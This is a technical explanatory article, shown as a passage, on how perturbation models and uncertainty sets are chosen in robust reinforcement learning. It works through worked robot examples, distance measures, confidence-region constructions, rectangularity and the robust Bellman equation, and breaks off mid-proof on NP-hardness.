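# The choice of perturbation model in robust reinforcement learning, and the guarantees that do not depend on it

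## What a perturbation model is and what choosing one involves

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act over many steps to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Much of this learning takes place in a simulator, because trial and error on a real machine is expensive and can be dangerous, but no simulator matches the world exactly. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil, 2023) gives the example of a mobile robot whose mass, friction, sensor noise and floor surface differ from the simulated ones, and notes that standard algorithms often perform badly after even small changes like these.

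In robust reinforcement learning, the designer tries to prepare an agent during training for differences between the training environment and the one where it will be deployed. The designer must first specify what may differ, where, by how much, and whether the differences are random or worst-case. This specification is called the perturbation model. Researchers disagree about how to choose it and how much the choice matters.

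### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition kernel P(s'|s,a), which gives the probability of reaching state s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A robot carries goods along a narrow path beside a ledge. It has two states, on the path and fallen, and once it falls it stays down and receives no reward. At each step on the path, it can hurry, for a reward of 1 and a 0.1 probability of falling, or creep, for a reward of 0.5 and no chance of falling. These figures are the nominal model, the probabilities and rewards that the designer assumes or simulates in training.

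A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives t steps from now has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the whole process stops at any given step, an interpretation that Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces to the original model of the 1950s. The discounted sum of rewards is the return. It is random, because the transitions are, so one works with its expectation. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s, and J(π) is the average of V over the possible starting states. With γ = 0.9, the value of always hurrying satisfies

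V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V + 0.1 × 0),

which gives V = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. An equation of this kind, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it, is a Bellman equation. For creeping it reads V = 0.5 + 0.9 × V, so V = 5. The robot always starts on the path, so these two numbers are also J. In the nominal model hurrying is the optimal policy, by a small margin.

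### Where the disturbance enters, and the two meanings of "kernel"

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, sorts disturbances by where they interrupt the exchange between agent and environment. A disturbance can alter the state or reward that the agent observes, the action it carries out, or the environment itself. It can act at every step, once per run of the task, or at some other interval.

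Observation and transition perturbations are the easiest to confuse, because the literature uses the word "kernel" for both. The transition kernel P(s'|s,a) is the probability that the agent moves to state s' after taking action a in state s. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) defines the noise kernel T(y|x) as the probability that the agent observes state y when the true state is x. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), observation alterations change only what the agent perceives, while dynamics alterations change the state that results.

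Suppose the path also has a wide stretch where hurrying is harmless, and the policy π is to hurry where the path is wide and creep where it is narrow. A faulty sensor reads "wide" on one narrow step in five, so T(wide|narrow) = 0.2. The robot's actual behaviour is now the disturbed policy, written ⟨π,T⟩, which hurries beside the ledge a fifth of the time. Although P is unchanged, the robot falls there with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per step.

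A fault in the motors can make the robot fall just as often. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two kinds of action disturbance, one in which an adversary's action replaces the chosen action with probability α, and one in which an adversary adds a perturbation to the chosen action. If one creeping step in five comes out as a hurried one, the robot again falls with probability 0.02. The sensor and motor faults are still different problems, because a robot that creeps everywhere ignores its observations and so is unaffected by the sensor fault, but the motor fault can still send it over the ledge.

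How rewards fit into the scheme is less settled. Gu and colleagues include a corrupted reward signal among their disturbances. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* excludes reward alterations when considering robustness in deployment, because the agent needs the reward only during training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) notes that a reward perturbation is a special case of a transition perturbation if one includes the reward in the state.

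### The remaining choices

The designer must also decide how much to assume about the noise. The strongest assumption is a single known kernel, for example that the sensor errs on one step in five. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume less. In their setting, the designer sees the true state during training but knows nothing about T, and the noise appears only after deployment. Their motivating case is a robot in a dangerous environment, where even mild, non-adversarial noise can lead to a wrong action that destroys the robot. Training then needs a substitute for the true kernel, called the design kernel. When no information is available, they suggest the uniform kernel, under which every state is equally likely to be observed. The third option is to specify a set of kernels, called the uncertainty set, without specifying which of them is the true one.

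When there are several candidate kernels, one can train for the average or for the worst. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contrasts domain randomisation, which trains on many perturbed versions of the environment and averages over them, with robust MDPs, which take the worst transition kernel in the set. The two approaches can lead to different actions. Suppose hurrying ends in a fall with probability 0.05 on half of the paths the robot will meet and 0.15 on the other half. Its value is then 6.90 on the first half and 4.26 on the second. Since creeping earns 5, hurrying is better on average (5.58) but creeping is better in the worst case.

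The worst-case objective has a standard form:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P),

where 𝒫 is the uncertainty set. The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy π, and a policy that attains the outer maximum is robust-optimal for that set. Grand-Clément describes the problem as a game against an adversary: the designer picks a policy, the adversary then picks the kernel in 𝒫 that hurts it most, and both choices come before the first step. In his basic version the adversary's kernel stays the same for the whole run.

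Choosing a perturbation model also involves deciding how closely to link the adversary's choices in different states. Suppose the robot must cross two narrow stretches, one with the drop on the left and one with the drop on the right, in a steady wind of unknown direction. No single wind is bad on both stretches, so the robot's worst case is better if the set requires the same wind on both. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose the worst wind separately for each stretch. It therefore includes combinations of winds that cannot occur, but it makes the problem much easier to solve.

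The modeller must also choose the set's shape. In *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Ou and Bi (2024) sort the options into three families: parametric sets, such as linear bounds on the probabilities; moment-based sets, which constrain quantities such as a mean; and discrepancy-based sets, which contain every model within a given distance of the nominal one. Linear bounds are the oldest and the most natural to write down, but according to Ou and Bi they can represent statistical uncertainty badly and lead to policies that are far too cautious.

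For a discrepancy-based set, the designer must also choose the radius, the largest distance allowed. Grand-Clément suggests deriving it from data, by giving each transition a margin that depends on how often it has been observed, so that the set acts as a confidence region. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, instead treat the radius as a model parameter that can express a preference for caution, and do not claim that a ball around an estimate contains the true model.

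### Four distances

Much of the work on discrepancy-based sets uses one of four distances. Let p be the nominal distribution over next states and q a perturbed one. Suppose a hurrying robot nominally stays on the path with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1, so p = (0.9, 0.1). On a gusty day, the probabilities change to q = (0.8, 0.2).

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. It measures how much probability has moved, but not where it went.

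Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over the outcomes. Here it is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044. Exchanging p and q changes the result to about 0.037.

The chi-square divergence is the sum of (q − p)²/p, here 0.01/0.9 + 0.01/0.1, or about 0.111. Nearly all of it comes from the fall, because dividing by p gives more weight to a change in the probability of a rare outcome.

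Wasserstein distance is the least total effort needed to turn p into q, where effort is the probability moved times the distance it travels, so it requires a distance between states. If probability 0.1 moves from the path to the foot of the ledge 3 metres away, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If the drop were a kerb half a metre away, it would be 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

The same gust thus has a different size under each of the four sets, and a radius of 0.1 means something different for each. The table gives the worst fall probability each set allows at that radius and the resulting robust value, for γ = 0.9 and a 3-metre drop.

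| Distance (radius 0.1) | Worst fall probability, hurrying | Worst fall probability, creeping | Robust value, hurrying | Robust value, creeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.200 | 0.100 | 3.57 | 2.63 |
| KL | 0.257 | 0 | 3.02 | 5.00 |
| Chi-square | 0.195 | 0 | 3.63 | 5.00 |
| Wasserstein | 0.133 | 0.033 | 4.55 | 3.85 |

Huang and colleagues warn that equal radii need not describe comparable perturbations, and the first column shows this. The zeros in the second column matter more. In the nominal model a creeping robot never falls, and both KL and chi-square divergence are infinite for any q that gives positive probability to an outcome with nominal probability zero, so a creeping robot cannot fall in any model within a finite radius. Total variation and Wasserstein sets do allow outcomes that the nominal model rules out. As a result, creeping is the better policy under KL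 and chi-square, while hurrying is better under total variation and Wasserstein. Which answer is sensible depends on whether the zero in the simulator represents a physical impossibility or an accident that nobody thought to program.

### What it means for a guarantee to survive

Papers in this field often state that a guarantee holds whatever the perturbation, or even when the perturbation model is wrong. Such a claim can be about the algorithm, the value or the policy, and it can easily be true of one without being true of the others.

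A guarantee about the algorithm is a guarantee that it converges. The robust value of a fixed policy can be computed by starting from any guess and applying the worst-case Bellman equation repeatedly. Grand-Clément shows that each round multiplies the error by at most γ, for any closed set in which the adversary may choose separately in each state. With γ = 0.9, less than one per cent of the initial error remains after 44 rounds. This bound does not depend on the set's shape or radius. But the algorithm converges to the robust value for the set the designer chose, and the proof does not show whether that set resembles the world.

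A guarantee about the value is a lower bound on the expected return, or an upper bound on the loss. Suppose the designer picks total variation with radius 0.1. The robot then learns to hurry, with a robust value of 3.57. On the real path, hurrying ends in a fall with probability 0.15 and creeping never does. This kernel lies inside the set, so the bound holds, and the robot's expected return is 4.26. If the true probability were 0.3, the kernel would lie outside the set and the expected return would be 2.70, below the bound, even though the algorithm would have converged just as well.

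A guarantee about the policy is the most demanding, because it requires the trained policy to still be the best one available. It fails even in the favourable case just described. Hurrying along the path earns the robot 4.26, which is above its floor, but creeping would have earned it 5.

### Four views and four questions

There are four main views on how to choose a perturbation model. The first is to model the expected disturbance as closely as knowledge allows. The second is to choose an uncertainty set for which the designer can still compute a robust-optimal policy, and to accept some loss of realism. The third is to regularise, that is, to add a penalty to the training objective, instead of describing the disturbance. The fourth is to look for policies that lose nothing under any noise kernel, so that the designer need not know the true one. Four disputed questions underlie the disagreement: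 how much optimal policies differ between perturbation models, what remains guaranteed when the assumed kernel is wrong, whether robustness to one kind of perturbation brings robustness to others, and how the choice of model changes the amount of data needed to learn.

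## The case for modelling the disturbance that is expected

Whether the robot should move quickly or slowly depended on which of the four distances was used, and only knowledge of the path could show which speed was right. The first view on choosing a perturbation model starts from this observation. It holds that an uncertainty set should contain the kernels the agent may meet and, as far as possible, no others, because the agent will prepare for the worst kernel in the set even if that kernel cannot occur.

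The robust value may no longer be a lower bound on the return if the uncertainty set leaves out the real disturbance. If the set includes disturbances that cannot happen, the agent may give up return to guard against them. Ma and Huang (2025) explain in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* that if the set contained only the true kernel, robust training would amount to training in the real environment. Adding another kernel either leaves the worst case unchanged or makes it worse, and a worse worst case makes the policy more cautious than reality requires. They admit that trimming a set does not rule out excessive caution, but a smaller set is less likely to contain a kernel that causes it.

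Unnecessary kernels in the uncertainty set can even make an agent's behaviour more dangerous. The total variation set included kernels under which a creeping robot could fall, so the robot hurried, although hurrying was the real danger. A designer who knew that creeping was safe and left those kernels out would have obtained the better policy.

### From samples to a set

A designer who has data from the real environment can use statistics to build a set from them. Russel and Petrik (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe the standard method before criticising it. For each state and action, the designer counts how many of the n recorded transitions led to each next state and divides by n. These frequencies form the estimated distribution, which is the centre of the set. The radius comes from a concentration inequality, a bound on how far an average over random samples is likely to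 be from its true value.

The method measures distance in L1, the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which is twice the total variation distance. The bound takes three steps to derive:

1. The L1 distance between the estimated and true distributions is twice the largest error in the estimated probability of any group of next states.
2. For a single group, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sample averages, says that the estimate exceeds the truth by ε/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nε²/2).
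3. S possible next states form 2^S groups, so the chance of an error that large in any of them is at most 2^S × exp(−nε²/2).

Setting the last expression equal to the permitted failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the radius:

ε = √((2/n) × ln(2^S/δ)).

With 10 possible next states, 1,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, 2^S/δ is 1,024/0.05, or 20,480. Its natural logarithm is 9.93, so the radius is √(0.002 × 9.93), or about 0.14. An adversary confined to this ball can move up to 0.07 of probability, half the radius, from the best next state to the worst.

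This calculation covers one state-action pair. The return depends on many pairs, so all the balls must contain their true distributions at once. The usual remedy is to divide δ equally among the pairs, which multiplies the quantity inside the logarithm by the number of pairs. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 pairs, and the radius grows from 0.14 to 0.17. With a million pairs, each still with ten possible next states, it would grow only to 0.22.

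The number of possible next states matters much more, because it appears as an exponent. Even a single pair with 100 possible next states needs a radius of 0.38. To keep the radius constant, the samples for each pair must grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. The number of pairs also grows with the number of states, so Russel and Petrik say the whole dataset must grow about quadratically.

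In return, the designer gets a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust value of every policy is a lower bound on its true value. The only assumption about the data is that the recorded transitions came from the true kernel.

But the bound is loose for rare outcomes. Suppose the robot has crept 1,000 steps without falling. With two possible next states and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives a radius of 0.094, so the set still allows a fall probability of 0.047 per step. The robust value of creeping drops from 5 to 3.52. An exact binomial calculation from the same data gives an upper limit of 0.003 on the fall probability, and a robust value of 4.87. In their experiments, Russel and Petrik shrink the Hoeffding sets by treating any transition absent from the data as impossible. This avoids much of the excess caution, but it also rules out any accident that hasn't yet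 appeared in the data.

### Why a confidence region is larger than necessary

Russel and Petrik's main objection would apply even to a perfectly tight confidence region. The designer wants a number that the return is unlikely to fall below, and a set can supply this number without containing the true kernel.

Let v be the robust value function, which gives the worst-case value of each state under the policy. The bound holds if, for each state and the action taken there, the set contains a distribution whose expected next value, computed with v, is no higher than that of the true distribution. A set that contains the true distribution meets this condition, as does a set that misses it but contains one at least as pessimistic. For example, if two next states are equally valuable and a third is disastrous, some distribution in the set must give the third at least its true probability, but the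 set can be wrong about how the remaining probability is split between the other two. A set with a 95 per cent probability of containing the true distribution is therefore more than is needed for 95 per cent confidence in the bound.

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one action has three outcomes, with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The designer expresses uncertainty about the outcome probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for this purpose, with means 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The aim is to find a value that the expected reward exceeds with 80 per cent confidence. The L1 ball for this confidence level has radius 0.277. An adversary confined to this ball can raise the probability of the bad outcome from 0.04 to 0.18, which lowers the expected reward to 0.025.

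Most of that radius reflects uncertainty about how probability is split between the two good outcomes, and that split does not affect the reward. The adversary can still use the whole radius to make the bad outcome more likely. Lobo and colleagues also compute the 20th percentile of the expected reward directly from the Dirichlet distribution and report 0.17. An exact calculation gives about 0.15, which is still six times the figure from the ball.

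Russel and Petrik propose two Bayesian constructions. Both start from a prior, a probability distribution representing what the designer believes about the transition probabilities before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior, from which a computer can draw many plausible transition kernels.

The simpler construction is a credible region. For each state-action pair, the algorithm draws 1,000 distributions from the posterior, centres a ball on their mean, and chooses the smallest radius that excludes no more than the permitted share of the draws. This still requires a union bound over the pairs, but an informative prior can make the balls much smaller.

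The second construction, RSVF, uses the argument about pessimism. It begins with a guess at the value function. For each state-action pair, it identifies the distributions that are pessimistic enough, meaning that their expected next value under this function is at or below the required percentile of the posterior. It then finds the smallest L1 ball that touches this set, solves the robust MDP with these balls, and obtains a new value function. If the balls are not pessimistic enough for the new function, the algorithm adds that function to a list and looks for the smallest balls that work for every function on the list. It stops when the balls are pessimistic enough for the value function they produce. Since this may never happen, the implementation switches to the credible region after 100 rounds.

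The smaller sets come with a narrower guarantee. A confidence region bounds the value of all policies at once, while the RSVF theorem bounds only the return of the policy the algorithm produces. RSVF's guarantee is also purely Bayesian. It takes the data as given and the true kernel as uncertain, so it depends on the prior. Russel and Petrik state that the method does not work for someone who needs a frequentist guarantee, which treats the kernel as fixed and the data as random.

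Their experiments measure the average gap between each method's safe estimate and the true optimal return. In a one-step problem with five next states, averaged over 200 simulated datasets, credible regions had smaller gaps than Hoeffding sets, and RSVF had smaller gaps still. On RiverSwim, a small test problem in which a swimmer tries to reach the far end of a river, the prior carried little information. Credible regions improved only slightly on Hoeffding sets, but RSVF improved considerably. In a population model with an informative prior, both credible regions and RSVF improved on Hoeffding sets. No robust method overestimated the true return in either of these last two problems, although the chosen confidence levels allowed occasional failures, so even the RSVF sets were larger than necessary.

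Lobo and colleagues go further and use no explicit set. At each Bellman update, their algorithm computes the one-step return under many kernels drawn from the posterior and takes a low percentile of the results. They prove that, with plentiful data, any credible region extends further in some direction than the set their method implicitly uses. The factor grows with the square root of the number of states. At the 95 per cent level, their formula gives about 2.5 for 10 states and 6.7 for 100.

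The table below gives some of their results. Each figure is a low percentile of the expected return across kernels not used in training, so higher is better.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding ball | 51.5 | 0.0 | −9,127 |
| L1 credible region | 67.3 | 369.7 | −6,013 |
| Weighted L1 credible region | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,408 |
| Percentile method, no explicit set | 68.5 | 458.0 | −4,577 |

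*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) also tests weighted regions, in which an error in the probability of one next state counts for more than an error in another. On the inventory problem, weighting closes nearly all of the gap between the credible region and the percentile method. On RiverSwim, the last three rows are too close to separate, since the figure of 68.5 has a margin of about 5 either way. A baseline called soft-robust beat the percentile method on inventory, scoring 460.6, but did much worse on the pest problem, at −6,933.

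### Sets shaped by knowledge of the domain

None of these constructions uses knowledge of why the estimated probabilities might be wrong, but the designer sometimes has it. *RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2014) studies a case where the source of error is known exactly. A designer may merge groups of similar states to make a large problem manageable, and the merged model then depends on how much weight each original state receives within its group. *RAAM* lets an adversary choose these weights. This reduces the bound on the return lost through merging from 4γε/(1 − γ)² to 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the smallest error with which the merged states can represent the optimal value function. For γ = 0.9, the bound falls from 360ε to 20ε.

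More often, the designer knows that several transitions share a cause. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) gives the example of a model of a patient's health, where each state is a medical condition and each action a treatment. Genetics, demographics and the physiology of the disease affect all the transitions between conditions, so if the estimate for one transition is wrong, the estimates for others are probably wrong in a related way. An uncertainty set that treats every state separately leaves out this relationship between the errors.

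Their factor model writes each row of the transition kernel as a mixture of a few basic distributions, called factors:

P(s'|s,a) = u₁(s,a) × w₁(s') + … + u_r(s,a) × w_r(s').

The factors w are uncertain, while the mixing weights u are fixed and known. Suppose there are two factors, stable and declining, and death is possible only under the second. One condition gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them equal weights. If the probability of death under the declining factor rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the overall probability of death rises from 0.02 to 0.04 in the first condition and from 0.05 to 0.10 in the second. The designer only has to specify the uncertainty in one number, and the weights determine its effect in every condition. The factors can come from a matrix factorisation of a kernel estimated from data.

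To keep the problem solvable, Goyal and Grand-Clément let the adversary choose each factor independently of the others. Because the mixing weights are never negative, the version of a factor that is worst from one state is then worst from every other state, which limits what the model can express. The steady crosswind described earlier does not fit, since it is dangerous on one stretch and harmless on the next. But the model leaves fewer quantities uncertain, so the set can be smaller. In two numerical examples, the resulting policy had a higher return than one trained on an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and in the nominal model. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the idea to problems where only some of the states share causes.

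In other problems, the designer knows the direction of the disturbance. Ma and Huang study trading agents that learn from historical prices. The agent's trades have no effect on those prices, but in a live market a large purchase pushes the price up and a large sale pushes it down, which traders call market impact. An ordinary ball cannot represent market impact because the ball is symmetric. If it allows a purchase to shift probability towards higher prices, it must allow an equal shift towards lower ones, so the agent prepares for price movements that its trades would not cause.

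Ma and Huang replace the ball with an elliptic set. Let u be the change to the nominal distribution, with entries that sum to zero. The designer picks several reference changes u₁, …, u_N, called foci, and the set contains every u for which

‖u − u₁‖ + … + ‖u − u_N‖ ≤ β.

A single focus at zero gives an ordinary ball around the nominal distribution. Two foci with Euclidean distance give an ordinary ellipse. The designer can choose different foci for buying and selling to stretch the set in the direction the trade moves the price. In the experiments, the adversary can alter only the price at which a trade goes through, and that price takes one of three levels.

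They trained agents on data from May 2021 to May 2022 and tested them from June to December 2022 with simulated market impact. The table shows the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to its volatility, for two shares and a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The momentum strategy is a simple rule that assumes recent price trends will continue.

| Method | Meta | Microsoft | S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|---|
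| Momentum strategy | −0.95 | 1.10 | 1.69 |
| Non-robust learning | 1.74 | −1.75 | −1.64 |
| Robust learning, ball | −0.28 | −0.82 | 0.17 |
| Robust learning, ellipse | 2.48 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

The ellipse did better than the ball on all three assets. On Meta, the ball did worse than no robustness at all, as one would expect if the agent was guarding against the wrong price movements. However, the evidence is thin, covering only three assets over one six-month period. On the S&P 500 fund, the momentum strategy had a higher Sharpe ratio than Ma and Huang's method, although they say theirs was consistently the highest. The settings are also hard to check, because the entries of the shift listed in their appendix for a purchase add up to −0.9, and changes in probability must add up to zero.

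### When the disturbance is unknown or changes

The main objection to this view is that designers often do not know what the disturbance will be. Data are of limited help, because a confidence region covers only the error in estimating the kernel that produced the data. Suppose all of the robot's recorded steps come from dry days. With ten next states, the region's radius is 0.14 after 1,000 samples and 0.014 after 100,000. The kernel for a wet day does not change, so a region that happened to include it at first may exclude it once the designer has collected more data. Market impact is an extreme case, since historical prices do not reflect trades that the agent has not yet made.

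The disturbance may also change during deployment, in which case the designer has to model its timing. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly reaches a fork. One branch leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and both lead back to the fork. The agent does not know which branch is which, but the arrangement never changes. A policy that follows the same rule at every visit can do no better than toss a coin each time, which for γ = 0.9 gives a robust value of 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin only at the first visit and remembers which branch led to the reward has a robust value of 4.29. If an adversary could swap the branches before every visit, memory would be useless and the robust value would return to 2.37. A designer who wrongly assumes that the disturbance may change therefore gives up almost half of the attainable value here. A designer who makes the opposite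 mistake may train an agent to rely on outdated information.

Defenders of this view can reply that data can at least fix the radius, even when nobody can describe the disturbance in detail. This works well when the agent will be deployed in the environment that produced the data, because the only error is estimation error, which the formulas above measure. For any other disturbance, the data must include examples. With recordings from several floors or several kinds of weather, a designer could measure the distances between the kernels and choose a radius that covers them. Ma and Huang had no such data. They tried five values of β between 0.1 and 0.00001 and kept the one that performed best on the training period, when the agent's trades had no effect on prices.

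## The case for choosing a set that keeps the problem solvable

Even a designer who knows the disturbance in detail, including how the errors in different states depend on one another, may be unable to use that knowledge, because for many uncertainty sets no practical algorithm can find the best policy. People who hold the second view on choosing a perturbation model therefore look first for set structures that let a computer find a robust-optimal policy, and then for the most realistic set with such a structure.

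The most important of these structures is rectangularity. In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the distribution over next states separately for each state and action. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for each state, but the distributions for different actions in that state may depend on each other. Every sa-rectangular set is therefore also s-rectangular. A set with one ball per state-action pair, like the Hoeffding sets described earlier, is sa-rectangular. According to Grand-Clément, the modern sa-rectangular model comes from Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), and the name "s-rectangular" comes from Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013).

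### The robust Bellman equation

Let 𝒫(s,a) be the set of distributions that the adversary may choose for state s and action a. For an sa-rectangular set, the robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of [r(s,a) + γ × Σ p(s') V(s')],

where r(s,a) is the reward and the sum runs over the next states s'. The agent takes the action with the best worst case, on the assumption that both sides will do the same from the next state onwards. For the robot beside the ledge, with total variation radius 0.1, the worst fall probability is 0.2 for hurrying and 0.1 for creeping. On the path, the equation becomes

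V = max(1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V).

Its solution is the robust value of 3.57 given earlier, and the maximum comes from hurrying.

Value iteration solves the equation by applying it repeatedly, as described earlier for a fixed policy. Starting from zero, the robot's value rises to 1, then 1.72, then 2.24, and approaches 3.57.

To see why this always works, let T(v) be the function that the right-hand side produces from a guess v, and let d be the largest difference between two guesses, v and w, in any state.

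1. Fix a state, an action and a distribution p. The entries of p sum to one, so the average of v over the next states exceeds the average of w by at most d. After discounting, the expression in brackets is at most γd larger for v than for w.
2. This holds for every p in the set, so the minimum over p is also at most γd larger for v.
3. It holds for every action too, so the same is true of the maximum over actions.
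4. Exchanging v and w gives the same bound in the other direction. T(v) and T(w) therefore differ by at most γd in every state.

An operation that shrinks every difference by a fixed factor below one is a contraction, and here the factor is γ. The proof requires only that each member of the set be a probability distribution, so neither the distance nor the radius affects the rate.

### What follows from the contraction

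A contraction of this kind has exactly one solution. If there were two, a distance d apart, applying T would leave both unchanged, so d would be at most γd, and so zero. Value iteration therefore converges to this solution from any starting guess, at the same rate as for a fixed policy.

Stopping too early can still give the wrong policy. With the KL set of radius 0.1, creeping is the robust-optimal policy, but hurrying looks better for the first four rounds because the values then reflect only a few steps of the future. Grand-Clément gives a safe stopping rule. If another round changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), the values are within ε of the solution, and the policy they imply loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) of robust value. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the robot's designer can stop when no value changes by more than 0.001, which takes at most 70 rounds. The policy's robust value is then within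 0.18 of the optimum.

The solution V* is the highest robust value that any policy can reach, including policies that remember the past. To prove this, let π* be the policy that takes the maximising action in each state, and let P* be the kernel made up of the minimising distribution for each state-action pair. P* belongs to the set because the set is sa-rectangular. The policy π* earns at least V* against every kernel in the set, because no distribution the set allows is worse for it at any step than the one in P*. With P* fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP, in which memory brings no advantage and π* takes the best action in every state, so no policy earns more than V* against P*. Therefore no policy has a higher robust value than π*.

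This policy is stationary, meaning it follows the same rule at every visit to a state, and deterministic, meaning it never randomises. It is also optimal from every starting state. The set need not be convex, and may be a finite list of candidates for each state-action pair.

The argument needs rectangularity only to ensure that P* belongs to the set. Grand-Clément proves that one can define the Bellman operator for any closed set and that it still contracts, although *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* states that contractive Bellman operators do not exist for non-rectangular sets. Without rectangularity, however, the operator's fixed point may be the robust value for a larger set, one that lets the adversary choose separately in each state. That value is a lower bound on the robust value for the designer's own set, but it may be far too low.

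### When the agent has to randomise

An s-rectangular set can express a cause that affects several actions at once. Suppose the robot must pass a boulder on the left or on the right, in a wind of unknown direction. Passing on the left ends in a fall with probability p and passing on the right with probability 1 − p, where p can be any number from 0 to 1. If the robot always goes left, the adversary sets p = 1 and the robot always falls. If it always goes right, the adversary sets p = 0, with the same result. If it tosses a coin, it falls with probability

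½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. Randomising is therefore strictly better than any fixed choice. An sa-rectangular set with the same range for each action would include a wind that is fatal on both sides, and no policy could help.

For closed and convex s-rectangular sets, most of the earlier results still hold. The agent now maximises over action probabilities, and the adversary responds with one joint choice for all the actions in a state. The same proof shows that the operator is a contraction, and *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that this makes value iteration attractive here too. A stationary policy is still optimal, and *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that a computer can find one in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some power of the problem's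 size.

Each round takes more computation, since it requires solving a small game between agent and adversary in every state instead of a separate minimisation for each action. The exact solution can also be irrational even when the inputs are not. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, all the inputs are whole numbers or simple fractions, but the optimal probability of the first action is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. But the agent never needs to mix more actions in a state than the number of independent unknowns there plus one, so two are enough when the wind is the only unknown.

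Randomising may be unacceptable for other reasons. Grand-Clément mentions healthcare, where a doctor would have to explain to colleagues why a random number generator chose the treatment. A designer who cannot accept a randomised policy has a reason to prefer an sa-rectangular set, even if it is less realistic.

The fork described earlier shows why convexity matters for s-rectangular sets. When the set contained only two arrangements of the branches, memory raised the robust value from 2.37 to 4.29. Adding all mixtures of the two arrangements makes the set convex, and the adversary can then choose the kernel under which each branch leads to the reward half the time. Under that kernel the first visit reveals nothing useful, so the robust value is 2.37 with or without memory. A stationary policy is optimal for the larger set only because the set includes this kernel.

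### What general sets lose

If the set links the adversary's choices in different states, the best action in one state can depend on states the agent is not in. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent makes a single decision in one of two places, and the same unknown p, between 0 and 1, affects both. In place A, its best action earns 1 − p. In place B, a safe action earns 0 and a gamble earns 2p − 1.

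If the agent always starts in B, it should play safe, because the adversary would answer a gamble with p = 0. Suppose instead that it starts in A or B with equal probability. If it still plays safe in B, the adversary sets p = 1 and the agent earns nothing in either place. If it gambles half the time in B, its expected reward is

½ × (1 − p) + ½ × ½ × (2p − 1) = ¼,

whatever p is. The gamble in B pays off for exactly those values of p that do harm in A, so it works as insurance. An agent in B therefore needs to know whether it might have started in A. A Bellman equation cannot take this into account, because it settles each state separately.

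Memory can also become useful, because what happens in one state carries information about others. If a steady wind pushes the robot to the left on one narrow stretch, the robot can expect the same on the next. In principle, the agent can stop using its memory after a while and lose little reward. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after the first 44 steps add up to less than 0.1. The policy would still be impractical to compute or store, because even two states and two actions allow more than 10^26 different histories by the 44th decision.

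The most serious loss is computational, because even finding the robust value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves all instances of one quickly. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses a map of n towns joined by one-way roads.

A traveller starts at home, follows one road per step, and earns 1 on each visit home, counting the start. The traveller makes no decisions. The adversary sets the probability of each road, and these probabilities must sum to one over the roads out of each town and over the roads into each town. To keep the return low, the adversary must keep the traveller away from home for as long as possible. But the condition on incoming roads limits the average time between visits home to at most n steps, where n is the number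 of towns, so the return is at least 1/(1 − γ^n). The adversary can reach this minimum only if the traveller always comes home after exactly n steps, which requires a round trip that visits every town once.

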